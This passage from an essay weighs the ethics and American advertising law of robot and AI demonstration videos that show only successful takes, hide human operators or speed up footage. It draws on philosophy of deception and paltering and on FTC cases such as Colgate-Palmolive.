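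The most important comparison would be between four groups. One would see the clip alone. Another would see it with a note that the experimenter had picked it because the robot succeeded. A third would watch all ten trials, like Enke's control group, and a fourth would only read that the robot had completed the task at least once. If the clip-only group gave much higher estimates than the group with the note, viewers had not been thinking about selection. If it also gave higher estimates than the group that saw no footage, the clip had persuaded viewers of more than the fact of one success. Some of that increase could be justified, because a smooth success is better evidence than a clumsy one. The experimenter would therefore need smooth and clumsy clips from both programs.

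Editing and human help need a separate test, because they affect what viewers believe about how the robot did the task. Researchers could show the same recording at normal speed, at four times normal speed, or at four times normal speed with a caption saying so. They could show a teleoperated robot with no label, with a small line of text like the one in the NEO film, or with a spoken statement that a person is steering. Participants would say how long the task took and who was in control, and their answers could be marked right or wrong.

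About 100 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and about 400 to detect a difference half that size. It would also help to have participants spend real money, for instance by betting that the robot will succeed on its next attempt, rather than only rate how much they trust it. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a study in which people rated an obviously malfunctioning home robot as less trustworthy but still obeyed it, even when its requests invaded their privacy or could not be undone. The experimenter should also ask participants how many takes they think the company filmed, but only at the very end, because the question would hint that there were other takes.

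## Is it wrong to publish only the best takes when every frame is real?

Suppose the maker of the table-clearing robot knows that it fails 19 times out of 20 and that many viewers will think the one clean run is typical. It publishes the clip anyway, uncut and without comment. The company has said nothing false, but whether it has done something wrong depends on what counts as deception and whether business has its own rules about that.

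### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A statement needs words or an agreed sign, such as a nod. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2019) gives the example of a man who packs his bags at the window so that his neighbours will think he is going on a journey. People might loosely call this a lie, but in the narrow sense he would lie only if he told the neighbours he was going. Similarly, an uncaptioned film of a robot at work can mislead viewers without being a lie in the narrow sense.

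Deception is much broader than lying. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Gestures, props and true statements can all do this. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed. If every viewer saw through the robot clip, the company would only have tried to deceive them.

Withholding information is harder to classify. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that people can deceive by omission, by letting someone acquire or keep a false belief, or even by keeping someone from learning a truth. Critics reply that keeping someone from a truth only leaves them ignorant, not mistaken. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, a page of quotations from another philosopher, presents a position in between, that deliberate withholding is deception when it leads the other person to a false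 conclusion.

The distinction helps with the 49 missing takes. If the company had filmed nothing and kept its test results private, the public would not know how well the robot works. Viewers who watch the clip and conclude that the robot usually works have a false belief based on evidence that the company made, chose and published. Publishing the clip is an act, even though it involves leaving out the other takes.

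The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a similar case, in which a person sincerely believes a claim and knows of serious reasons to doubt it, but asserts it without mentioning them so that others will think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Carson counts this as an attempt to deceive, according to James Mahon's review of his book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Mahon agrees, although he would not call it withholding. The deception is about the strength of the evidence, so it makes no difference if the claim turns out to be true. Start-up founders often believe in their robots, and this case suggests that their sincerity would not settle whether a selective video deceives.

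Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) count selective reporting as paltering and give an example from tournament bridge, Zeckhauser's hobby. He might mention that he and his partner reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship but leave out that one pair in ten did so and that his other results were usually worse. The robot clip does the same with pictures. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that a palter is often as wrong as a lie would be in the same circumstances, and sometimes more harmful, because palterers are less likely to get caught.

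### How palterers and their targets judge it

People who palter, or mislead others with true statements, tend to disagree that this is wrong. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, all about negotiation.

In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems, half of the participants could tell the truth or lie ("This car has never had problems"). The other half could tell the truth or palter, which means misleading with true statements, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. Of those who could palter, 71% did, compared with 55% of those who could lie, although the lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and the palter only 60%. Participants rated the palter 4.05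 and the lie 2.12 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 7 was the most ethical.

The people being misled saw much less difference between paltering and lying. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each sell an imaginary piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who secretly worked for the experimenters. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to use it commercially. Some buyers admitted this, some lied, and some paltered by saying, truthfully, that they had only developed residential property before. Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million for those who heard the palter and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie. After learning the buyer's real plans, sellers rated the honest buyers' honesty at 5.99 out of 7, the palterers' at 2.98 and the liars' at 2.32. The difference between palterers and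 liars was not statistically significant.

Two further experiments compared the two sides' ratings of the same behaviour.

| Situation | Rating by the person who gave the answer (1–7) | Rating by the person who received it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined car sale, seller palters | 3.42 | 2.49 |
| Land sale by online chat, buyer told to palter | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Land sale by online chat, buyer told to be honest | 6.1 | 4.6 |

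The gap in the car sale comes partly from the wording. Rogers and colleagues told the buyers that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts while creating the opposite impression, a description that would make almost anyone look bad. In the chat experiment, buyers told to be honest still rated themselves 1.5 points higher than the sellers rated them, so only about 0.7 of the 2.2-point gap for palterers seems to come from paltering. That difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. But a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway, which may have made honest buyers look worse than they should have.

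One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other papers. Her collaborators report who handled the data for this one on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* page. Three of the other four say that she did not collect any for the six experiments, and Zeckhauser does not know. The three say she was involved in a pilot survey in which 52% of 184 executives admitted paltering in some or most of their negotiations. The survey figure therefore deserves more caution than the experimental results.

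In the Gemini dispute, Google defended the parts of the film, while its critics objected to the whole. Both sides may have been sincere. People who make a selective film know that each part of it is true, so they may feel that they have told no lies. Their own sense of fairness is therefore a poor guide to whether the film misleads.

### The case against the film

The argument that the robot company deceives its viewers has four premises.

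- By publishing the film, the company invites viewers to treat it as evidence of how the robot ordinarily performs.
- The company knows that the take is not representative.
- Many viewers do not correct for this.
- Knowingly causing a false belief that matters to someone's choice is deception, even if every part of the message is true.

Carson links deception to wrongdoing through a moral presumption against harmful deception. People who act on false beliefs cannot pursue their own ends effectively, as when a family spends thousands on a robot that cannot clear the table. Weightier considerations can override the presumption against deception, so the company may still have a defence.

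#### "We only claimed that it can"

The company could deny that it invites any conclusion about how the robot usually performs. It could argue that it claims only that the robot can clear a table, and that one success is enough to prove this.

One successful take shows that a robot can do a task, even if 49 others failed. A company claiming only this could print the number of failures under the clip without weakening its claim. If it would rather not, it probably expects viewers to conclude more from the clip. It might also fear mocking headlines, but those would hurt sales mainly because buyers care how often the robot works.

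Whether this is wrong also depends on where the clip is shown. Engineers at a conference will ask about the success rate, so they are likely to conclude fairly little from the clip alone. Customers who see it above an order button are more likely to imagine the robot in their own kitchen. Schauer and Zeckhauser hardly count it as paltering when a dealer calls a used car a "cream puff", because buyers know to ignore such vague sales talk. A film of a robot picking up plates is much more specific.

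#### "We didn't know it was unusual"

The company in the example cannot plead ignorance, because it has watched nearly all of its takes fail. A start-up that has never measured its robot's success rate might have that excuse. It does not believe the robot is unreliable, and on the traditional definition people can deceive only about what they believe to be false. Carson's definition is wider and requires only that you intentionally cause a false belief that you do not believe to be true. By this definition, a founder who does not know how often the robot works, but wants viewers to think it works reliably, deceives them if they believe it and are wrong.

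A company that publishes a misleading clip while honestly believing its robot is reliable has made a mistake but hasn't deceived anyone. This can happen when it films one take, gets lucky and publishes the result. A founder who expects next year's version to work every time doesn't have the same excuse, because the company is using the clip to sell this year's version.

#### "Everyone knows that advertisements select"

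If all viewers allowed for selection, none would end up with a false belief. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept in principle that a practice everyone expects deceives nobody and is no longer paltering. Readers of a CV, for instance, know that a list of "representative" publications is not representative.

But a reader who has seen many CVs has some idea how far to discount them, while a viewer who knows that companies choose their takes still doesn't know whether this company chose from five or from 50. In the earlier calculation, confidence in the robot was 82% with five takes and 52% with 50. The experiments on selected evidence also suggest that many people don't discount at all unless prompted.

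Some writers offer a similar defence of lying in business negotiations, saying that negotiators have tacitly agreed to allow it. The philosopher Charles Sherwood replies in *A Lie Is a Lie* that if this were so, making the agreement explicit could make no real difference. The same test works for films, although Sherwood sets aside paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. If viewers already assume that they are watching the best of 50 takes, a caption saying so would tell them nothing new and would not hurt sales. A company that expects the caption to hurt sales does not really think that its viewers already assume this.

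#### "Buyers should check"

A buyer who spends a lot of money because of one clip has been careless, and the company might say it is not responsible for that. Most people would expect a buyer to have a used car inspected. But a buyer can't check the number of takes, because only the company knows it, and often nobody outside the company can try the robot before ordering it.

Buyers could ask about what a video omits, but they cannot question a film, and a company may not answer an email. In an earlier experiment that Rogers and colleagues describe, sellers of a computer with a faulty hard drive never disclosed the fault to buyers who did not ask directly. Carson's *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales* (2015) includes not deceiving and answering questions fully and honestly among the duties of salespeople. Holley (1998), in *Information Disclosure in Sales*, argues for a general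 obligation to disclose whatever a buyer needs to judge the purchase reasonably. For a household robot, that would surely include roughly how often it works.

People judge a misleading remark more harshly when it answers a question. In the last of the paltering experiments, 255 people imagined misleading a car buyer about the engine. Those whose buyer had asked about it rated their own ethics at 2.74 out of 7, compared with 3.41 for those who had volunteered the misleading remark. By that standard, a company that posts a selective clip is less at fault than one that answers "every frame is real" when a journalist asks how many takes it needed.

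#### "We never meant to mislead anyone"

The company could also accept that some viewers will come away with a false belief but say this was an unintended side effect of making an attractive film. Carson relies on a similar distinction. A witness to a murder who testifies falsely because he fears for his life is lying, but he may not intend the jury to believe him.

If deception requires intent, this defence could succeed. The company would have misled people without deceiving them, since many philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. But the defence is convincing only if the company would be just as happy for viewers to draw the right conclusion. The witness's safety depends on what he says, not on whether the jury believes it, whereas the robot company makes more money if viewers believe that the robot usually works. Once the company knows that people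 are drawing the wrong conclusion and that a line of text would correct many of them, leaving the text out looks like a choice. Even if that isn't deception, someone who knowingly lets others come to harm for profit is at fault.

### Is business a game with its own rules?

Another defence grants that the film deceives but denies that this is wrong in business. Albert Carr made the best-known version of this argument in a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, which compared business to poker, where a good bluff does not reflect on the player's morals. In a passage collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he justified the comparison by saying that business has "the impersonal character of a game". A lecture outline of the article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, also gives his practical argument that a company that refuses to bluff puts itself at a serious disadvantage.

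Carr was probably right about how common such conduct is. Sherwood cites a simulated negotiation in which 96 business students knew that a supplier's part would become obsolete within three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 2% of the students told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. But the supplier wanted an honest answer, so the result hardly shows that everyone had agreed to the rules.

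The comparison with poker fits a household even less well. Poker players know that the others will bluff, and they may bluff too. Carson defends some misstatements about bargaining positions, but only when the speaker has good reason to think that the other side is doing the same. People watching a robot video are not bluffing the manufacturer. Many of them have not decided to buy anything and do not think of themselves as players in a game.

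Carson's preferred test is a version of the golden rule. If you claim that you may treat others in a certain way, you cannot consistently object when someone treats you or a person you love the same way in similar circumstances. Suppose the robot company buys finger joints from a supplier because of a film in which one joint survives a long stress test, then learns that the other 49 joints tested broke. If its managers would object, they have a reason not to publish their own clip. But managers who would honestly blame only themselves pass the test, so it will not persuade everyone.

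Carr's most serious point is that honesty puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company that prints "3 successes in 50 takes" may lose its customers to a rival whose robot is no better, and go out of business without having protected anyone. This is a good reason to blame a small company less and to want the same rule for every company, but the viewers' belief is still false. Competition also doesn't force companies to deceive, because they can show easier chores that their robots do well.

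Rogers and colleagues found that paltering can also hurt the palterer. In the chat negotiation, buyers told to palter made 16% more profit when they reached a deal, but 15% of those pairs failed to reach one, compared with 2% of the pairs told to be honest. With the failures included, the two groups earned about the same. A robot company, though, suffers reputational harm only if someone finds out, and outsiders rarely learn how many takes it filmed.

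### Five versions of the table robot's film

The clip described so far is the best of 50 takes, shown without a label. If the company uses it to sell the robot, it is paltering, which means misleading people with true information, and it wrongs any buyers who rely on the impression the clip gives. The wrong comes from the gap between what viewers believe and how the robot performs. If the robot had succeeded in 48 of the 50 takes and the company had picked the one with the best light, it would still have chosen one take out of 50, but viewers who assumed that the robot usually works would have been right.

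Disclosing the number of takes removes most of the problem if the company also says how many succeeded. A company that wrote only "chosen from 50 takes", hoping viewers would think all 50 had worked, would still be misleading them with a true statement. A company that puts "The robot cleared the table in 3 of 50 takes" where viewers will see it can publish the clip with a clear conscience, and anyone who still buys the robot takes a known risk.

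Playing a film at four times normal speed is also acceptable if a label says so. Batori (2018) points out in *Photographic Manipulation and Photographic Deception* that manipulating an image does not necessarily lead to false beliefs, and a viewer who reads "4x speed" knows how to correct for it. But viewers still don't know about the hidden takes, and the label could even make them less suspicious, because a company that is candid about one thing seems likely to be candid about the rest. If the film is also the best of 50 takes, the company should disclose that number too.

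Hiding a human operator is much worse than publishing only the best takes. Viewers of a household robot video will assume that the robot is acting by itself unless something tells them otherwise, so they will be wrong about the event on the screen. Even viewers who discount the clip because they know advertisements are selective will be wrong about who cleared the table. The company could say that it only wanted to show off the hands and arms, which is a respectable aim but no reason to hide the operator. A video without words would not be a lie in the narrow sense. The caption "our robot clears the table" would be a palter, misleading but literally true because the robot's arms did move the plates, and "fully autonomous" would be a lie.

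For the concept film, suppose the company scripts a fixed sequence of movements for one table, to show what next year's software should be able to do. It films the robot following the sequence and titles the result "Demonstration of our home robot". Every frame is real, but the robot on sale can't do this. The film would be harmless if it were presented as a concept film. The philosopher Jennifer Saul holds that people can lie only when they take themselves to be vouching for the truth of what they say, which novelists and actors normally do not. Calling the film a "demonstration" is a way of vouching for it. If the company uses the word knowing that viewers will take the film as a record of what the product does, the title is a lie. None of the other four versions contains a lie, and changing that one word would correct this one.

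### Where the main views part

Whether the false title is worse than the silent film depends on why lying is wrong. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe three traditions. For Kant, knowingly asserting a falsehood is incompatible with the liar's own dignity, so the title crosses a line that the silent film does not, although the silent film may be wrong for other reasons. Other philosophers object that a lie takes away the victim's ability to choose. A hidden operator does that to a buyer as surely as a false title does, so for them the two films are about equally bad. Utilitarians look at the consequences, and here the silent film may well be worse, because it gives a former employee much less to contradict than a false title does.

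Views also differ about deception that does no harm. Most people who see the table robot film will watch it for fun and never buy a robot. Carson's presumption covers only harmful deception, so on his account the company has done them little or no wrong, though he leaves open that other kinds of deception may be wrong. Mahon complains in his review that Carson gives little consideration to the idea that lying is wrong because it manipulates people or abuses their trust. Someone who shares Mahon's concern would say the company has also wronged the casual viewers, though less seriously than the buyers.

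It is hard to find a plausible view on which all five films are acceptable. Carr's comes closest, but it requires the viewers to have joined the game. Someone who thinks that only false statements are wrong would accept the unlabelled best take and the hidden operator, but would also have to accept the man in the police uniform.

### Who loses besides buyers

Companies often publish films long before they sell anything, so it may be years before a buyer can complain. In the meantime, other people act on the films.

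Honest rivals lose because viewers become more suspicious of everyone. Schauer and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a calculation. If 5% of messages are palters, someone who believes everything is wrong 5% of the time. Someone who rejects every message that looks at all suspicious catches all the palters but also rejects a tenth of the true messages, and so is wrong 9.5% of the time. Trust therefore makes more sense. If the share of palters rises to 10%, believing everything leads to errors 10% of the time and suspicion only 9%, so suspicion makes more sense. The balance tips at one palter in 11 messages, assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. Beyond that point, a tenth of honest companies' true messages are rejected because of what others did. A company with a robot that works nine times in ten would then struggle to get anyone to believe its film.

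The same reasoning implies that paltering benefits companies most where it is still rare and people are trusting. Home robots are new, and most households have never been let down by one. Early films can therefore mislead people most, and the companies that publish them use up trust that later companies will need.

Investors can judge a demonstration better than households can, since they can ask for test results before they invest. Investors who don't ask may fund the company with the best video instead of the one with the best robot. Even a professional who sees the machine in person can misjudge it, as Gene Munster did with Tesla's robots at the "We, Robot" party.

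Workers don't have test results, and they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy the product. A young cleaner or programmer might give up on a trade because a video suggests that machines already do the job, or an employer might cut staff before the machine is ready. If a hidden operator controls the robot, the company is also passing off that worker's skill as the robot's.

Policymakers can trust these films too much or too little. A minister who believes the table robot film might plan for care homes with fewer carers. One who has learned to dismiss all such films might ignore a real advance, and advances in this field can come quickly, as Physical Intelligence's work on Holson's challenge did. Nobody has measured how often demonstration films lead to either mistake, and officials have other sources of advice. But officials usually cannot tell from a film alone whether they are trusting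 it too much or too little, though the company that shot it often can.

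## When does advertising law call a demonstration deceptive?

The maker of the table robot told no lie in the narrow sense, but a company can break American advertising law without lying. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, even when the company makes no false statement and doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Ignorance and lack of intent are therefore much weaker defences in law than in ethics.

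### The FTC's test

Congress did not define "deceptive." In a letter to a House committee, the FTC (1983) drew a test from decided cases, which the FTC (2016) restated in a policy statement. Under this test, an advertisement is deceptive if it contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

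The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. It judges the impression made by the whole advertisement, including pictures and sound, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", in the words of a court it quotes. Not every misreading counts, so calling pastry made in America "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people think it all comes from Denmark. But a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, the advertiser is liable for the false one. The experiments on selected evidence suggested that a sizeable minority of people take selected results at face value. If people watching demonstration videos do the same, and if the FTC considers their reading reasonable, that would be enough to make a video deceptive.

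Materiality is easy to show for a demonstration. The FTC presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics are material, and considers information about performance likely to be material. It also presumes materiality when the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need a fact the seller left out.

According to the FTC, a company may break the law if its first contact with a buyer is deceptive, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. This matters to companies that disclose more on their order pages than in their videos, as 1X did. A money-back guarantee is no defence either, although the FTC may take it into account when deciding whether to prosecute. The FTC is less inclined to act over products that, unlike home robots, are inexpensive, bought often and easy to judge, because sellers who cheat buyers lose their repeat business.

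Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a duty called substantiation. In a separate policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasoned that an advertiser who makes an objective claim implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. The duty also covers implied claims. A company that finds supporting evidence only afterwards has still broken the law, though the FTC will often drop the matter if the claim turns out to be true.

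A start-up that has never measured its robot's success rate is therefore in a worse position legally than ethically. If its film implies that the robot usually works, the company needs a reasonable basis for that claim before publishing, and a single good take shows only that the robot can do the task.

### The sandpaper test

The leading case on demonstrations is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965). It began in a period of distrust of television. According to *Razzmatazz Is Okay, But Hocus-Pocus Is OUT!*, a paper on the advertising industry of the time, FTC officials claimed that complaint letters about deceptive television advertising rose from about 20 to about 1,000 a month after news broke in 1958 that many quiz shows were rigged.

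In 1959, Colgate-Palmolive advertised a shaving cream called Rapid Shave in three one-minute commercials devised by the agency Ted Bates. *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1961) gives a shot-by-shot account. In one commercial, the American football player Frank Gifford takes off a sandpaper mask to reveal a heavy growth of beard. A hand spreads the cream on what looks like coarse sandpaper, and a razor immediately cuts a clean path through it. "It was apply . . . soak . . . and off in a stroke," the announcer says, pausing for at most a second before and after "soak". The screen then splits to show the sandpaper and Gifford's cheek being shaved at the same time.

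The surface in the film was a mock-up, a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. The makers used it because real sandpaper of that type needed to soak for about 80 minutes, which was far too long, and because it looked like plain coloured paper on the television of the day.

Colgate argued that viewers would understand from the word "soak" that time had passed. The commissioners did not get that impression, even though they had watched the films knowing that the case might depend on that word. Google's note about shortened sequences in the Gemini film was clearer, but a viewer absorbed in the pictures could easily miss it too.

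The hearing examiner dismissed the complaint, but the commissioners overruled him in December 1961. They found that the commercials misrepresented how fast the cream worked and that the hidden plexiglass was a separate deception. Their order was so broad that it seemed to ban every prop in television advertising. The FTC's lawyer told the appeals court that it would be deceptive for a celebrity to praise a brand of iced tea while drinking something else. Judge Bailey Aldrich (1962), in *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, found the case notable mainly for "the extremes to which the dispute has led the parties", and his court set the order aside. The FTC wrote a narrower order, but the same court rejected the section on props, and the FTC took the case to the Supreme Court.

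Because Colgate had by then conceded the point about speed, the justices assumed that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper as shown and considered only the use of plexiglass. They accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that the viewer was watching that experiment. Colgate admitted making the first two claims but denied making the third.

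### Why a false proof deceives when the claim is true

Colgate's main argument was that buyers care only about the product. Its lawyers wrote that a buyer wants to know whether it "will look and perform the way it appeared on his television set". On this view, a buyer loses nothing if it does.

The Court rejected this by seven votes to two. A misrepresentation is material if it helps persuade someone to buy, even when it concerns something other than the product's qualities. Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion relied on similar older cases. A shop may not invent a high "usual" price, even if the sale price is fair. A seller may not pass off reprocessed goods as new, even if they work just as well. A seller also may not invent a testimonial from a respected source, even if the product deserves one. In each case the seller uses deception to get around a buying habit it considers irrational.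 The Court held that buyers are entitled to want to see proof, even if the seller thinks this is irrational.

Colgate offered a cleverer comparison, to an advertiser who copies a celebrity's genuine written testimonial onto different paper because the camera can't pick up the original writing. Warren agreed that this might be harmless, but only because the proof offered is the celebrity's word, which exists. The Rapid Shave commercials offered as proof an experiment that viewers were supposed to be seeing for themselves, but no viewer had seen one.

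He also had little sympathy for the technical difficulty. If nobody could show a simulated test truthfully, that would mean "television is not a medium that lends itself to this type of commercial". During the hearing, according to the trade magazine Sponsor (1964), three justices pressed the point that half a dozen words on screen could have told viewers they were watching a re-creation. Colgate's lawyer was alarmed at the effect such a notice would have on viewers, which was good evidence that the difference mattered to sales.

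The order that the Court upheld applies when the advertiser presents a "test, experiment or demonstration" as actual proof of a claim that matters to the sale, but it is not actual proof because of the "undisclosed use and substitution of a mock-up or prop". An advertising agency has a defence if it neither knew nor had reason to know about the prop.

Mashed potato can therefore stand in for ice cream, which melts under studio lights. Actors may eat it with delight, because nobody is offering it as evidence. But if the advertiser invites viewers to see for themselves how rich and colourful the ice cream is, the potato is false proof. The 1961 decision gives similar examples. Hot red wine can stand in for coffee in a drama, but not in a close-up advertising the coffee's dark colour. An announcer may wear a blue shirt because it looks white on screen, but may not point to it while selling soap.

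Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, dissented on this point. He thought that the law should compare the picture on the screen with the product, and that what happened in the studio was irrelevant. Television of the time made a white towel look grey and a blue one white. If Colgate had washed a white sheet in a rival's detergent on camera, the sheet would have looked dingy, and a real test would have misled viewers. A mock-up that corrected the distortion would have been more truthful.

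Harlan was right that film of a real event can still give an inaccurate impression, which is a useful point about selected footage. But under his test, viewers must trust that the advertiser has checked the claim in private, and the commercials show the risk. The plexiglass supposedly only corrected for the camera, but it also hid an 80-minute wait. Harlan accepted that this other misrepresentation might justify a broad order, and would have sent the case back to the FTC to decide.

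The majority's reasoning closely fits several AI films. Google defended the Gemini film by saying that the model really had produced the answers shown. Colgate made a similar defence, and the reply to Google would be that viewers also thought they were watching a spoken conversation. A company that hides a robot's operator would have the same problem, even if the robot could do the chore alone on another day. No court has ruled on either argument.

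### Soup and a monster truck

Campbell's soup advertisements raised the question of whether a demonstration can be deceptive when the product shown is real but has been arranged. The photographs showed a bowl of soup, apparently diluted as the label directed, with plenty of vegetables and other solids at the surface. According to the complaint published by the FTC (1970), clear glass marbles in the bottom of the bowl were holding the solids up.

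The marbles made Campbell's soup look fuller than a bowl a customer would prepare at home, and the FTC called this a deception although it involved no "affirmative misstatement of fact". Campbell could have argued that a photograph of an ordinary bowl makes the soup look thinner than it is, because the solids sink out of sight. The company agreed to an order against pictures or demonstrations that do not accurately represent its food. A group of law students called SOUP (Students Opposing Unfair Practices) wanted future advertisements to disclose that the FTC had challenged the earlier ones. The commissioners replied that they had the power to require this but had more important work to do, and doubted that a public apology in 1972 or 1973 for marbles in 1968 would achieve much.

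Because Campbell settled, no court reviewed the reasoning. Still, the case extends the idea in *Colgate-Palmolive* from a fake object to a prepared scene. A film crew that glues down the plates without disclosing it, or puts them exactly where they were in a robot's training examples, is doing something close to what Campbell did.

In October 1990 Volvo ran advertisements in which a monster truck named Bear Foot drove over a row of cars and crushed all of them except a Volvo estate. The film had been shot in Texas, and the state's attorney general found that the crew had reinforced the Volvo's roof and weakened the supports of other cars. Volvo said it was re-creating a real event in Vermont at which one of its cars had survived. It withdrew the advertisements, published corrections and paid the state's costs, and in 1991 Volvo and its agency each agreed to pay $150,000 to settle FTC charges.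 Under *Colgate-Palmolive*, the film would have been deceptive even if the Vermont story was accurate, because it presented a re-creation as a real test.

### Why puffery is a weak defence

Puffery is vague praise that the law assumes nobody relies on. The examiner in the Rapid Shave case considered the sandpaper demonstration "harmless exaggeration or puffing", a dramatic way of making the point that the cream wets a beard well. This view had some merit, since few people shave sandpaper. The commissioners answered that puffery is the seller's opinion, which buyers discount, whereas Colgate had claimed as fact both that the cream would shave sandpaper and that viewers were seeing it happen.

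The line between puffery and a factual claim is not always obvious. In 1978 the FTC decided that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was not puffery when the phrase appeared alongside other grossly exaggerated claims. A demonstration, however, is among the most specific claims an advertiser can make. A robot company may call its machine the future of housework, but if it shows the machine clearing a table, it has made a claim that people can check.

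### Genuine footage that is merely selected

None of these cases settles whether it is deceptive to show only the best of 50 takes. The table robot's plates and movements were real, and viewers were right to believe they were watching it clear a table. *Colgate-Palmolive* covers false proof of a claim, and here the proof is genuine, although it proves less than many viewers think.

American law has a rule about unrepresentative results in the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023, 16 CFR § 255.2(b)). Under this rule, when an advertisement relates a consumer's experience with a key feature of a product, viewers will probably take it to be what buyers can generally expect. The advertiser must either have evidence that the result is representative or clearly disclose what buyers generally get.

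In one example, an advertisement for heat pumps features three customers who truthfully report saving $100, $125 and $150 a month, but fewer than 20% of buyers save even $100. The FTC considers the advertisement deceptive even with the words "Results not typical", because its research found that such warnings did not adequately change what people took from testimonials. The advertiser should instead give a figure such as the average saving. Until the FTC revised the Guides in 2009, a clear warning that others might not get the same result could be enough.

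In other examples, a national advertiser of heat pumps may not quote savings achieved only in a warm climate, and a weight-loss programme may not give the typical result of customers who stayed for six months if four-fifths dropped out. A robot maker would be doing much the same if it based its success rate only on kitchens like its own, or only on runs that nobody had to interrupt.

#### Does the rule cover a company's own film?

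As worded, the rule does not cover a company's own demonstration, because it applies only to endorsements. The Guides define an endorsement as a message that consumers are likely to think reflects the experience or views of someone other than the advertiser. A demonstration can qualify even if nobody speaks. A film of a famous golfer hitting a particular brand of ball is an endorsement, and so is a live stream by a student whom a developer pays to play its game. The rule would therefore apply if a robot maker paid a well-known YouTuber to film the robot clearing a table, but not if the company's own engineers filmed the same take.

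This distinction is odd, because the company knows about the failed takes in both cases. One of the Guides' examples closely resembles the table robot. A celebrity filming an infomercial watches five attempts to roast a chicken in 20 minutes, and every bird needs 45. The celebrity then takes a perfect chicken out of a second roaster and promises "perfect chicken every time". Both the celebrity and the advertiser are liable, but the advertiser would be liable even without a celebrity, because the promise is false and the scene is staged.

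The same reasoning arguably applies to a company's own films, because the Guides set out how the FTC interprets Section 5, which covers all advertising. Under the Guides, an endorsement may not convey anything that would be deceptive if the advertiser conveyed it directly. The FTC's 2024 advice that demonstrations must reflect normal use also supports this view. However, people may identify with a satisfied customer and expect the same result, while treating a company's film as a display of what the machine can do. The FTC also stresses that the Guides are not regulations, so it would have to prove in each case that the advertisement was deceptive.

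#### Implied claims and omissions

The FTC could also apply its general test instead of the endorsement rule. It would argue that a film of a home robot clearing a table, shown to potential buyers, implies that the robot will usually do this in their homes. If the film does imply this, the claim is false for a robot that fails 19 times out of 20, and it is almost certainly material.

The FTC's account of omissions in the 1983 letter supports this. A literally accurate advertisement can be deceptive if it creates a reasonable but false expectation and omits the fact that would correct it, though an omission is not deceptive merely because the missing information would help consumers. The company therefore has no general duty to publish its number of attempts, but it must not leave viewers with a false expectation. Publishing the success rate is one way to meet that duty.

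Whether viewers have that expectation is a question of fact. The FTC can sometimes read an implied claim directly from the advertisement, and the Supreme Court held in *Colgate-Palmolive* that the agency needed no survey. In other cases it needs outside evidence. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that shoppers assumed Native people had handmade them there. But it held that selling a nearly new car at close to list price without mentioning certain kinds of previous use was misleading, because buyers would assume the car had not had such use. The FTC could decide either way about a film of a robot succeeding, because the film conveys more than silence would but doesn't state how often the robot succeeds.

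The FTC has objected to selection itself in related situations. Under the Guides, a shop that displays customer ratings but hides those below four stars misleads people, because the page appears to reflect all the reviews. A drug company may not call an acne treatment "clinically proven" based on one good study while withholding a larger, better one that found no significant benefit. In a 1981 case against the microwave oven maker Litton, the FTC held that a headline about a survey was deceptive because the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised, even though the ad disclosed this in fine print.

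In an older case, Standard Oil of California advertised a petrol additive around 1970 by attaching a clear balloon to a car's exhaust pipe. The balloon filled with black smoke before the car used the additive, and looked clear after six tankfuls. The FTC held the advertisements deceptive because viewers would take the clear balloon to mean nearly clean exhaust, although many pollutants are invisible. A federal appeals court largely upheld the decision in 1978. As with the robot, the problem was what real footage led viewers to believe.

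Each of these cases involved something that the table robot film lacks, such as a star rating that appears complete, the words "clinically proven", a headline about a survey, or a picture that misrepresented the effect even in the run it showed. No American decision appears to hold a company liable solely for publishing a genuine, unaltered success and withholding the failures.

#### What remains untested

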